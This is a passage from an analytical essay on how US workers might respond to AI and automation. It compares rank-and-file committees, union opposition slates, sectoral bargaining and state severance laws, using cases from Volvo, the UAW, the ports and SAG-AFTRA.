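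The committees' effect on disputes is hard to isolate. During a 2021 strike at Volvo's truck plant in Dublin, Virginia, a committee linked to WSWS campaigned against the contracts that the UAW recommended. Members voted down three of them, the first two by about 90%, and then narrowly accepted the third in a second vote. Much of the workers' anger predated the committee, and they expressed it through the union's own ballot.

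American law also restricts these committees where there is a union, because only the union has the right to bargain. In *Emporium Capwell* (1975), the Supreme Court held that employees who bypass their union to press an employer for separate talks can lose their protection from dismissal. Employees are also bound by any no-strike clause their union has signed. A committee has more freedom where there is no union, because the law generally protects employees who walk out together over their working conditions, though the employer can hire permanent replacements.

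Opposition slates, which run for office inside the union, have achieved far more. Sean O'Brien's slate took about two thirds of the vote in the Teamsters' 2021 election. In the UAW's election, Shawn Fain got about 38% in the first round and won the run-off by 483 votes, a tenth of the votes Lehman received. Both men then won the contracts that ended or shrank lower pay tiers. The UAW caucus that had backed Fain voted to dissolve itself in 2025 after internal disputes. This roughly fits Hyman's account of reformers in office, although a single caucus is weak evidence.

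### Who would gain from each

A new union president would not help a worker in an insurance office with no union, and the PRO Act would help her only if enough of her colleagues wanted to organise. The workers most exposed to AI are mostly in the same position. A sectoral agreement would cover her without a vote at her workplace. A works council would need only a few interested colleagues, if the law allowed one, and Swedish-style support would go to her as an individual.

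The quickest help available in the United States is a state severance law, which is less ambitious than any of these proposals. In *Fort Halifax Packing v. Coyne* (1987), the Supreme Court held that federal law did not preempt Maine's requirement of severance pay when a large plant closes. New Jersey now requires employers of 100 or more people to give 90 days' notice of a mass layoff and a week's pay for each year of service. If the call centre were in New Jersey, a worker on $50,000 with ten years' service would get about $9,600, with or without a union. A state legislature can therefore give everyone much of what unions usually win through effects bargaining.

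At the ports, sectoral bargaining would have changed little, because the dockworkers already had one contract for the whole coast. Union members ratified it by nearly 99%, so a rival slate would have struggled to do better on automation alone. A different result is most likely in Norfolk, where a state agency buys the cranes and Virginia law stops it from bargaining. The Economic Policy Institute also wants Congress to pass the Public Service Freedom to Negotiate Act, which would require states to let public employees bargain. Even that might not change the result in Norfolk, because the dockworkers work for the company that runs the terminals, not for the agency.

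Hollywood unions already bargain with many employers at once, but their contracts bind only the companies that sign them. A law that extended the actors' terms to every American producer would stop non-union productions from using synthetic performers on easier terms. It would not cover foreign studios, such as the London company behind the synthetic performer Tilly Norwood.

An opposition slate might have made more difference at SAG-AFTRA. Matthew Modine, who later voted against the 2023 deal, lost the union's 2021 presidential election by only about 52% to 48%. With him as president, the union might have extended its 118-day strike to seek tighter rules on synthetic performers.
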